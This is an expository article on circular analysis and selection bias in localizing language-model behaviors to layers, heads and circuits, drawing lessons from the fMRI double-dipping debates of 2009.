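# Circular inference in localizing behaviors to model layers and components

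## What it means to localize a behavior, and how the evidence can become circular

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Many of its findings are localization claims, which state that a behavior depends on a named part of the model or that the part represents it. One much-studied behavior is indirect object identification. For example, a competent language model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) recounts how earlier work traced this behavior in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, to a set of attention heads, some of which move the candidate names toward the output while others suppress the name that occurs twice.

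Engineers act on claims about where a behavior is located. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow of locating the components behind a behavior and then altering them. If those components are the wrong ones, or affect the behavior much less than reported, altering them will work less well than expected.

Researchers usually gather the evidence by scoring many parts of the model, picking those with high scores, and reporting how strong their effect is. If they use the same data to pick the parts and to measure the effect, part of the reported effect comes from the selection itself. This error is called circular analysis, or double dipping, and brain-imaging researchers debated it publicly around 2009.

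### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it but adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

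Because the contributions add up, an investigator can ask what any one of them was worth to the final prediction.

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads. Each head computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then adds information from the relevant positions to the current position. The feed-forward block consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number from the input, called its activation, and adds to the stream a fixed vector multiplied by that number.

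Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To get units that respond to fewer unrelated things, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a learned feature. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. A location may also be a connection, the path from one component's output to a later component's input.

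"Component" covers all of these, and even a model that is tiny by current standards has many of them. The 160-million-parameter Pythia language model that Dahiya and Blondin studied has 144 attention heads and about 37,000 neurons.

### How the main methods score a location

Probing tests whether a property is readable at a location. The investigator records the activations there for many labeled examples, trains a simple classifier (the probe) to predict the label from them, and uses the probe's accuracy as the score. The investigator repeats this at every layer and often claims the layer with the highest accuracy as the location.

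A contrast localizer compares two sets of stimuli and keeps the units that respond more to one set. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of writing style that worked this way. Its researchers fed a model texts in opposite styles, such as positive and negative, averaged each neuron's activation over each set, and marked neurons that were clearly more active for one style as candidates for switching off.

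Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, while patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. The investigator then measures how much the behavior changes, commonly using the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. Dahiya and Blondin, for example, replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, in a few middle layers of the 160-million-parameter model. Early in training, this raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. The position mattered at both times, but what the model computed there reduced its preference for the right answer early in training and increased it by the end.

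Circuit discovery applies this scoring to connections and keeps the high scorers as a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out the task. Exact patching needs separate runs of the model for every connection and every example, so most pipelines estimate the scores from gradients instead. The usual test of the finished circuit is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, define it as

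faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is the logit difference and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reaches the full model's logit difference, and 0 means that it recovers nothing.

In steering, investigators add a vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the residual stream at one layer and measure how far the output moves in the intended direction. They usually try many layers and strengths, and the pair they settle on is called the operating point. A strong result there is often treated as evidence that the behavior is located at that layer.

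### Circular analysis and its two forms

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defined double dipping as using one data set both to select something and to analyze what was selected, and later work has mostly followed this definition. Double dipping distorts the result whenever the reported statistic is not independent of the selection rule under the null hypothesis, that is, when no effect exists. Circular analysis "recruits the noise", in the words of *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019). Every score is a true effect plus noise, so a rule that favors high scores favors components whose scores happened to be raised by noise.

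The independence condition matters because selecting a location is not a problem in itself. If an investigator studies layer 12 because an earlier paper identified it using other data, the noise in the new data did not influence the choice.

One form of the error, which does not require a search over locations, is choosing what to measure and measuring it on the same examples. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points into two groups, even when both groups come from the same distribution. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 500 prompts can generally label all 500 correctly even when the labels are random. Researchers who work with probes would not report that training accuracy as a result. But choosing the fifty most responsive neurons on a set of prompts and then reporting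 how responsive they are on the same prompts is the same kind of error, because choosing neurons amounts to fitting a classifier whose weights are all 0 or 1.

The other form is to search many locations and report only the best, which can happen even in work that looks careful. Suppose an investigator trains a probe at each of 32 layers, tests every probe on prompts it never saw, and reports the accuracy of the best layer. Each of the 32 accuracies is an unbiased estimate for its own layer, but the highest tends to be too high because the investigator used the same test prompts to choose the layer.

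A year later, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, distinguished two questions that a search raises. The first is whether there is an effect anywhere, which is a problem of multiple testing because searching more places gives more chances of a false alarm. The second is how large the effect is at the chosen place, which is a problem of selection bias. Correcting for the number of places searched can settle whether an effect exists and still leave the reported size too high. Estimating the size from fresh data at the chosen place corrects this.

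### Where the noise comes from

All this depends on noise, and it isn't obvious where the noise in a neural network would come from. A brain scanner gives a different reading each time, but a language model with fixed weights returns the same logits for the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Repeating an ablation on the same prompt also gives the same effect to several decimal places.

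The noise enters through the choice of prompts. A localization claim is hardly ever about the 200 sentences in a data file. It is about a kind of input, such as sentences with a repeated name, of which the 200 are a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for benchmark questions, and they carry over directly. The variance of an average score over *n* independent questions is

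(Var(*x*) + E[σ²]) / *n*

where *x* is the model's expected score on a question and σ² the variance that comes from randomly sampling the answer. Reading logits or probabilities directly, as most localization work does, sets σ² to zero. It does nothing to Var(*x*), the variation between questions.

That variation is considerable for localization scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a connection's importance as an average over the population of inputs, which a finite data set can only estimate. They computed exact patching effects for individual prompts in GPT-2 Small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

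Averaging over a hundred independent prompts would reduce a standard deviation of half the mean to a standard error of 5 percent of the mean. But for weak connections and those near the cut-off, a small shift can still change whether the circuit includes them. Méloux and colleagues resampled the data set 100 times with replacement and reran circuit discovery each time. Two of the resulting circuits shared on average only 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either, across three models and three tasks.

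The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, and prompts in this field seldom are. Investigators typically write a few sentence templates and fill them with different names or numbers. Two prompts from one template share its wording, its length and whatever quirks the model has about it, so the second adds less information than a fresh sentence would. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the general mistake, which is to treat dependent observations as independent. A standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety benchmarks, divides the number of prompts by the design effect

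1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ the correlation between prompts that share one. Take 500 prompts from 20 templates, 25 to each, with a correlation of only 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, and the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 147 independent ones.

Gaps of this size occur in real data. On a reading-comprehension benchmark in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made standard errors about three times as large. Repeated outputs from a single prompt are a more extreme case. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every output as independent would have inflated the effective sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold. Dahiya and Blondin guard against this problem by resampling whole templates when they compute intervals. On the stricter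 of their two measures, the effect of their selected heads had the same sign in all four models, but the interval excluded zero in only two.

Circularity is also harder to see when prompts share a template. The selection rule can fit more noise than one would expect from the number of prompts, and randomly splitting one template's prompts into a selection half and a test half puts the template's quirks in both.

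### Ten heads with no effect

Suppose ten attention heads contribute nothing to a behavior on average. Ablating any one of them raises the logit difference on some prompts and lowers it on others, and the change has a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An investigator ablates each head on 100 independent prompts, so each head's average change has a standard error of 0.1. The figures below are invented but typical of what chance produces.

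| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, first 100 prompts | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.14 | 0.02 | −0.03 | **0.18** | 0.07 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Average effect, 100 new prompts | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.13 | **−0.03** | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

Head 7 stands out in the first row with a score of 0.18, which is 1.8 standard errors above zero. That would pass a one-sided test at the 5 percent level if the investigator had looked only at head 7. A paper that names head 7 and quotes 0.18 reports the measurement accurately, but the head has no real effect, and the apparent effect disappears on new prompts.

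This draw is not unusual. If the ten scores are independent, the highest averages about 0.15 over many repetitions, but the same head's score on new prompts averages zero. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates. When heads have real effects, the top score still tends to overstate the effect, because chance has usually raised it.

### Faults that are not circularity

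A localization claim can fail for reasons unrelated to double dipping, and those faults need different remedies. To distinguish them, one can ask whether the fault would disappear with unlimited prompts of the same kind. The error from double dipping would, because as the noise shrinks, the best-scoring head becomes the truly best head and its score becomes correct, but the other faults would remain.

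The most familiar mistake is to assume that a model uses a property because a probe can decode it. A probe may decode a noun's grammatical gender from layer 8 with perfect accuracy on fresh prompts even if nothing later in the network uses that information. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate probing as weak causal evidence and recommend following it up with an intervention. Interventions can be confounded too. Dahiya and Blondin note that patching in a head's output from another prompt can also bring in that prompt's name, so an apparent improvement may come from the new name rather than from removing the old contribution. To avoid this, they used an average over many names.

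A claim may also be accurate for the inputs tested but wrong for the wider class it describes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, notes that a component responsible for a behavior on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another. Testing new prompts built from the same templates would not reveal this. It also would not show which circuit is correct if several satisfy the same criteria equally well. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this possibility from the sampling instability they measured.

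Another problem closely resembles circularity. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) observes that faithfulness guides both the search for a circuit and its evaluation. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well under conditions that never arise in the intact model. Searching on one set of prompts and evaluating on another removes the double dipping, but a flaw in the measure will favor the same wrong circuit both times.

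## What brain imaging learned about selecting and testing on the same data

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain while a person performs a task. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically around 100,000. Researchers compare each voxel's response under two conditions, such as viewing faces and viewing houses, and call the difference a contrast. They often select a group of voxels with a strong contrast, known as a region of interest, for closer study. A voxel has the same role as an attention head or neuron in a claim about a language model, because each is one of many noisy candidates from which the researcher keeps the best.

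### How common the error was and how much it distorted

Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42 percent). Another 20 (14 percent) described their methods too vaguely to judge. The 57 papers are not necessarily wrong, since a circular analysis may be incidental to a paper's main point, and the survey could not measure how far each result was off.

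To see how large the distortion can become, the researchers reanalyzed scans of the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognizing objects. Participants had looked at pictures from several categories while judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether they could use a simple classifier to identify, from the pattern of activity alone, the picture's category and which judgment the participant was making.

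They first used all the scanner runs to select every voxel that distinguished any two conditions at *p* < 0.001. Then they trained the classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. This second step looks like held-out testing, and similar methods were widespread at the time. The classifier decoded both category and task with more than 90 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, but the same procedure performed equally well on randomly generated numbers.

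The error was in the first step, choosing voxels with all the runs. This favored voxels whose noise happened to line up with the conditions in the same way in odd and even runs, so the two halves were no longer independent. When the researchers chose voxels without the test runs, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for task decoding on the real scans. Category decoding on the real scans fell to about 75 percent but remained significant. The circular analysis had produced one false finding and exaggerated a true one, and the two had looked equally convincing. An investigator makes the same mistake by picking neurons using a whole set of prompts, then training and testing a probe on separate halves of that set.

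A strict statistical test at the selection stage does not necessarily prevent this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels under four conditions, A to D. They made a block of 100 voxels respond equally to A and B and not at all to C and D, then added noise. They searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and found the right region. They then used the same data to test whether the region responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, so a valid test would give about 5 false alarms in 100 runs at the 5 percent level and about 1 at the 1 percent level. Their test gave 20 and 9.

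The correction established that some activity exists in that area, but it could not guarantee the area's exact outline. A voxel at the edge was more likely to be included if noise had raised its response to A, and the same noise then made A look stronger than B. Circular selection can therefore distort comparisons other than the one used for selection if they share a condition with it.

The distortion is larger when noise has more influence on which candidates are selected. It grows with the number of candidates and with how noisy they are. It is smaller when the chosen voxels must form a solid block, because a voxel far from the block is excluded even if noise gives it a high score. Picking the fifty best neurons from anywhere in a language model has no such constraint, so it is more like the decoding example, where the selected voxels were scattered.

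### Localizers and orthogonal contrasts

Imaging researchers had two established ways to select a region without biasing the later test, and in 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published an exchange about which was better. One was the functional localizer, a short, separate scan used only to find the region. To study the brain's face area, for example, a researcher shows each person faces and objects for a few minutes, marks the voxels that respond more to faces, and measures those voxels in the main experiment.

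Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defended the use of localizers. They pointed out that researchers can find regions such as the face area in almost anyone within minutes, but that the position of these regions varies from person to person. Averaging brains by anatomical position therefore mixes one person's face area with another person's neighboring tissue. A localizer avoids this mixing. It also leaves a few regions to test instead of many thousands of voxels, which makes real effects easier to detect.

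In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) described the localizer as one part of a larger experiment, run separately. Suppose researchers want to know whether attention increases the response to faces. The full design has four cells: faces and houses, each with and without attention. With a localizer, a researcher measures faces and houses without attention in one session, and perhaps only faces in the next. Measuring all four cells together would also show whether attention affects the response to faces more than the response to houses, and the researcher could find the region from the overall difference between faces and houses, then test the effect of attention on the same data. Friston and colleagues concluded that localizer scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of what a region does.

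Friston and Henson (2006), in their commentary on the defense of functional localizers, wrote that only the practice of imaging would resolve the debate. Later work favored localizers on the question of differences between people. *Subject-specific functional localizers increase sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses* measured how much sensitivity group studies lose when regions vary in position, and described the effect as highly detrimental. Language models have the same problem in a stronger form. The seventh head of layer 9 need not do the same job in two different models, so an investigator comparing models has to localize in each of them.

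The alternative, selecting and testing on the same data, depends on the two contrasts being statistically independent. Researchers often checked this by looking at the contrast weights. If they select voxels by A + B, the weights are (1, 1). If they test A − B, the weights are (1, −1). Multiplying the weights pairwise and adding gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the weights are orthogonal. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that this is not enough. What matters is whether the two *estimates* are independent when no effect exists, and that also depends on how much data each condition has. With independent noise of variance σ² and *n*_A and *n*_B measurements,

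Cov(A + B, A − B) = Var(A) − Var(B) = σ²/*n*_A − σ²/*n*_B

This is zero only if the two conditions have the same number of measurements. If A has more, its average is more precise, so when a voxel has a high A + B by chance, the cause is usually noise in B. Selection then makes B look stronger than A.

The bias can be large. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of (*n*_B − *n*_A)/(*n*_A + *n*_B), which is −0.5 with 150 measurements of A and 50 of B. If a researcher takes voxels that contain only noise and keeps the 1 percent with the highest A + B, those voxels will average about 2.7 standard errors above zero on A + B, and therefore about 1.3 standard errors below zero on A − B.

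The same arithmetic applies when an investigator selects neurons for being active overall on 150 prompts of one kind and 50 of another, then tests whether they respond more strongly to one kind. Using equal numbers of prompts may not remove the bias, because the formula also assumes equal variances. The bias remains if activations vary more across one kind of prompt than the other.

For a general linear analysis, Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the condition

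*c*_selectᵀ (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ *c*_test = 0

where the *c*'s are the contrast weights and *X* is the design matrix, which records the condition at each measurement. Their example has faces, places and objects. Selecting visually responsive voxels with weights (1, 1, 1) and testing faces against the rest with (1, −½, −½) looks safe. But if faces had as much scanning time as the other two together, the condition fails. It also needs an extra term when noise carries over from one measurement to the next, as it does in fMRI.

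Selecting voxels that respond to the experiment in *any* way is no safer. It keeps voxels with large effects in either direction and discards those near zero, so a later test on the same data gives too many false positives in both directions. Ranking attention heads by the absolute size of their effect causes the same problem.

### The decision procedure

Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned these results into a series of decisions.

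1. Decide whether the study needs selection at all. A researcher can test every location, correct for the number of tests and report the whole map, which treats all locations equally.
2. If the study does need selection, work out whether the reported statistic would be independent of the selection rule if no effect existed. Choosing a region by anatomy alone passes this test. If the researcher can demonstrate independence, all the data should serve for both selection and measurement, since splitting would waste some.
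3. Otherwise, split the data, selecting on one part and measuring on the other. The noise in the two parts must be independent. In fMRI this means assigning whole scanner runs to one part or the other, because successive images within a run have related noise.
4. If splitting is impossible, model what the selection does to the result, for example by simulation, or mark every affected number in the figures so that readers do not rely on it. The paper calls marking a last resort. It also notes that methods for modeling the selection had yet to be developed for brain imaging.

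Cross-validation uses the data more fully than a single split, because every part eventually serves as test data. The researcher divides the data into several parts, holds out each in turn, and combines the results. The researcher has to repeat the selection each time, using only the data outside the held-out part. Selecting once on all the data and then cross-validating repeats the error from the decoding example.

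The usual objection to splitting the data is that it leaves too little to detect an effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reply that power is a good reason to choose one correct analysis over another, but not to choose an incorrect one. A researcher willing to accept more false alarms can raise the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.1 or 0.2 and report the change. Circular analysis also produces more false alarms, but the size of the increase is unknown.

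They also recommend running the complete analysis, including every selection step, on random numbers or on a brain area where no effect should exist. Finding an effect there reveals a fault in the analysis, but finding none does not prove that the analysis is sound. Some distortions appear only when real effects are present, as in the simulation with conditions A to D, where the region was truly active.

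### The survey of implausibly high correlations

A second paper from 2009 drew more public attention, partly because it had circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined studies that related brain activity to differences between people, such as how anxious or empathetic they were. Some of these studies reported very high correlations, including one of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a single brain area to angry speech.

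The suspicion came from a standard result about measurement error. If two measures are noisy, the correlation one can expect to observe between them is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality questionnaires at about 0.8 and that of a voxel's response at about 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship would then show up, on average, as a correlation of about 0.74. Many published values were higher.

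Researchers rarely explained in their papers how they had arrived at these numbers, so Vul and colleagues emailed those behind 55 articles, which together contained 274 significant correlations. They received details for 53 of the articles. Vul and colleagues report in the main text that 28 of the 53 (53 percent) used a circular analysis, but their appendix lists 29 circular and 24 independent studies. They do not explain the difference, though either count is slightly more than half.

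In these studies, researchers computed the correlation with the personality score at every voxel, kept the voxels where it passed a threshold, and reported the correlation for the average of those voxels or for the best one. In ten other studies, researchers also used the same scans to choose voxels and to measure the correlation, but they chose the voxels by comparing two tasks within each person. Vul and colleagues did not count these ten studies as circular, because the choice of voxels did not depend on the personality scores. Using the same data twice was harmless there, as Kriegeskorte's second step allows.

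Vul and colleagues showed how badly the circular analysis can go wrong by simulating 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and a behavioral score, all of it random noise. They kept the voxels with a positive correlation at *p* < 0.01. With only ten people, a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to pass that threshold, so every surviving voxel had a strong correlation by construction. Averaging these voxels made the correlation stronger still, because the part of their activity that happens to follow the score is common to all of them, while the rest differs from voxel to voxel and cancels out. In the resulting scatterplot, the points lie neatly along a line, which reassures readers that no outlier is responsible for the correlation.

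To illustrate the problem, the researchers also correlated the temperature at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 securities over ten trading days, then averaged the securities whose correlation passed a high threshold. They obtained a correlation of −0.87, which would be useless for predicting prices on the eleventh day.

Circular selection can make two groups appear to differ when they don't. One study reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another region showed the opposite pattern. But the researchers had picked the insula location because it had the highest correlation in men, and the other location because it had the highest in women. This inflated the correlation for one sex at each location and left the other unbiased, so random data could have produced the same pattern. An investigator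 who finds attention heads on one task, and then shows on the same prompts that they matter little for a second task, risks the same illusion of specificity, because selection inflates the measured effect only on the first task.

### Valid tests with inflated effect sizes

The criticized researchers replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, 2009) that they had run a single test, a search over all voxels with a correction for its size, and had not tested anything twice. On this view, the correlation at the surviving voxels only described the result. They accepted that such correlations are too high, but estimated from Vul's survey that the excess was about 0.12. They also showed by simulation that studies of typical size would rarely produce a large correlation from noise alone.

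Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, made a similar case in more statistical terms. They distinguished inference (is there an effect?) from estimation (how large is it?). If researchers set the threshold so that noise has at most a 5 percent chance of producing even one false alarm anywhere in the brain, then the voxels that pass are, with 95 percent confidence, all real. The pure-noise simulation does not describe such a study. But the correlations at those voxels are the highest of perhaps 100,000, and readers should not compare them with a correlation from a single test. Nichols and Poline thought the fault lay in how results were labeled, and recommended reporting significance and effect size separately.

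They also corrected the argument from reliability. Reliability limits the true correlation in the population, but the correlation in a small sample can exceed that limit by chance. With 25 people, a sample correlation is uncertain by roughly ±0.4, so an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.7.

Vul and colleagues, in their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), conceded that a properly corrected search is a valid way to show that a correlation is not zero. They did not accept that everyone had treated the numbers as mere description. One study had compared its circular correlation with an ordinary one between two behavioral measures, and concluded that brain activity explained 74 percent of the variance where a questionnaire explained 16 percent. That comparison only makes sense if 74 percent is an estimate of the real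 effect.

They also rejected the figure of 0.12, which is the difference between the average circular correlation and the average independent one. The two averages come from different studies of different questions, so the difference is a poor measure of how far any one result was off. Sample sizes also differed, with an average of 18 people across the studies in the survey but 12 in those that reported correlations of 0.8. The only reanalysis they knew of, by Poldrack and Mumford, found that a circular correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 with cross-validation, which reduced the variance explained from 66 percent to 31 percent. One case can't establish how large the inflation typically is, but it shows that the inflation can be large even when a real effect exists.

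So the two camps agreed more than their tone suggested. The table separates corrected searches, whose tests are valid, from analyses whose tests are invalid.

| What the researcher does | Is the test valid? | Is the reported size accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches everywhere with proper correction and reports which locations pass | Yes | No, too high |
| Selects without correction, then tests the selected locations again on the same data | No | No |
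| Selects with proper correction, then tests a related contrast on the same data | No | No |
| Selects on one data set, measures on another and reports every result | Yes | Yes, on average |

Some studies did not correct properly for multiple comparisons, however. Vul and colleagues found that several accepted any cluster of at least 10 neighboring voxels that each passed *p* < 0.005. One of these studies claimed a false-alarm probability below one in a million for each voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated noise with that study's scanner settings, nearly every run contained a cluster that passed. The minimum cluster size should have been 41 voxels. They suspected that researchers had misread a published table, which gave values for a single slice instead of a whole brain. They found this mistake in only a minority of the papers, but it had passed peer review in prestigious journals.

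The last row includes the condition "reports every result" because independent selection does not prevent inflated correlations when a researcher reports only the significant ones. Yarkoni (2009) showed this in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*. Suppose a study of 20 people tests ten regions chosen by anatomy, each with a true correlation of 0.4. With a threshold of *p* < 0.005 to allow for the ten tests, the study will detect the effect in any one region only 13 percent of the time. An observed correlation must reach 0.6 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true correlation, and the average significant correlation is 0.69. Yarkoni concluded that small samples and strict thresholds caused most of the inflation in the literature.

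A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but further inflates the effects that pass it. More data reduces both problems. Yarkoni cites two studies by related teams on the same personality trait and brain region. The first found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 in 14 people, and the second found a correlation of −0.28 in 53 people.

Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, classed the problem of selecting and testing on the same data as ordinary selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI. Vul and colleagues traced it to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Edward Cureton, who chose test questions that predicted random outcomes and then measured the test's validity on the same data. The measured validity was high, and Cureton called such a figure "baloney".

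### The dead salmon

The most famous demonstration from this period concerned the number of tests. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues presented a study in which they scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, then analyzed the scans as they would a living person's. With a threshold of *p* < 0.001 and no correction for the number of voxels, a few voxels in the fish appeared to respond to the photographs, but none did after standard corrections.

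At a p-value threshold of 0.001, about 100 of 100,000 voxels without any signal will pass by chance. *The Failure of Blobology*, a later critique of brain imaging, dismisses the dead fish's responses as scanner artifacts that confused the popular press. Whatever their cause, an analysis that finds thought in a dead fish cannot be trusted to find it in a person. Interpretability methods have produced comparable results on neural networks with random weights.

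The salmon and the circular correlation illustrate different errors, though researchers often combined them. The salmon study tested thousands of voxels without correcting for the number of tests, but it did not then measure the selected voxels again in the same data and present the result as further evidence. If it had, the plot would have shown a clear response to the photographs, because the voxels were selected for showing one. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe this combination as common. A researcher selects voxels at an uncorrected threshold, and the second analysis makes it easy to overlook that the first was inadequate.

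### How far practice changed

Correcting for the number of voxels is now the mainstream practice, according to *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* (Yeung, 2024). The study looked at papers from 2019 to 2022 that cited a well-known defense of uncorrected thresholds. Of 225 such papers, 152 used the citation to justify their own threshold, and only about a fifth of those strictly followed the cited article's recommendations. Because the sample includes only papers that cited this defense, it can't be used to estimate how common uncorrected thresholds are overall, but it does show that researchers could still publish with one a decade after the salmon study.

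Circular selection has also persisted. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a review of 86 imaging studies of people who had lost language after a stroke, lists ten with circular regions of interest. In most of the ten, researchers defined a region using one group, such as healthy volunteers, and then compared that group with another in the same region. This biases the comparison in favor of the first group, because the region was selected partly on noise in that group's data. Studies in the review reported up to 64 analyses each, and none corrected for multiple analyses.

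With other recording methods, researchers may select time windows as well as locations in the brain. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a review of electrical recordings of the brain's response to visual symmetry, quotes an early paper whose researchers chose their time windows after inspecting the difference they wanted to test. The review commends them for disclosing this. It notes that researchers more often alternate between looking at the data and analyzing it for months, until they no longer know which came first. Such choices can greatly affect the results, as shown when many teams analyzed the same brain data set and reached different conclusions.

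Sorting data can bias results just as selecting it can. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe researchers who find that a treatment has no average effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because a neuron that looked quiet partly by chance will usually look less quiet the next time. The same problem applies to any study that groups a model's components by their scores before fine-tuning and then reports how each group changed on the same measure.

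None of these reviews repeated Kriegeskorte's count on the same journals with the same criteria, so they cannot show whether the rate has fallen from 42 percent. In studies that relate brains to personality or behavior, researchers have turned their attention to sample size. Researchers at Washington University School of Medicine and the University of Minnesota analyzed scans from nearly 50,000 people and found that such studies need thousands of participants to give reproducible results, but typical ones had a couple of dozen. Two years later, they warned in The Transmitter that tuning methods to get the largest effect from a small data set worsens the winner's curse. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) reports trouble reproducing one such link and suggests testing only one or a few summary measures instead of the whole brain.

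The word "circular" has also acquired a broader meaning. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, applies it to studies that present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Suppose researchers report a striking overall pattern in the brain's wiring, and their evidence is that random networks lack it. If already accepted features of the wiring are enough to produce the pattern, and the random networks lack those features too, the comparison was bound to show a difference. Rubinov found at least one probable case in 56 percent of the network-neuroscience studies evaluated, and extrapolated to more than three thousand papers over a decade. The extrapolation is rough, and Rubinov did not assess how much the problem affected each paper's conclusions.

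The 56 percent and the 42 percent from 2008 count different faults, so they can't be compared. Unlike double dipping, the circularity Rubinov describes can't be fixed by testing on new data, because the pattern is real and will appear there too. The remedy is a stricter null model that already includes the known features. If a circuit in a language model outperforms randomly chosen heads, the reason may be only that heads in certain layers matter more for almost every task. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the circuit would test whether the circuit matters beyond this layer effect.

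## Finding the selection steps and estimating how much they inflate a result

A localization study usually involves several choices that depend on data, but only some of them distort the reported number. A reader can find these by working back from that number through the analysis and noting every point where the researchers ranked candidates, applied a threshold, took a maximum or inspected a plot before deciding what to do next. The number is probably too high if, at any of these points, other prompts could have led to a different choice and the prompts that guided the choice also went into the number.

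| Method | What the researchers select | Number at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The layer with the best accuracy | That layer's accuracy and its lead over other layers |
| Contrast localizer | The units with the strongest contrast | How selective those units are |
| Ablation and patching | The heads with the largest effects | The effects of those heads |
| Circuit discovery | The connections to keep, and the size or faithfulness at which to stop | The circuit's faithfulness, or its size |
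| Steering | The layer and strength | The change in behavior at that operating point |

### What each method selects

The main selection step in probing is choosing the layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe at each of 32 layers and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated score on the training set, then reported results on separate evaluation sets. The chosen layer's training score is probably slightly inflated, but the choice cannot bias the evaluation results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, also chose its layers without using the final test data. But its published probe accuracies come from the same validation responses used to choose the layers, and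 the paper warns against treating them as independent confirmation.

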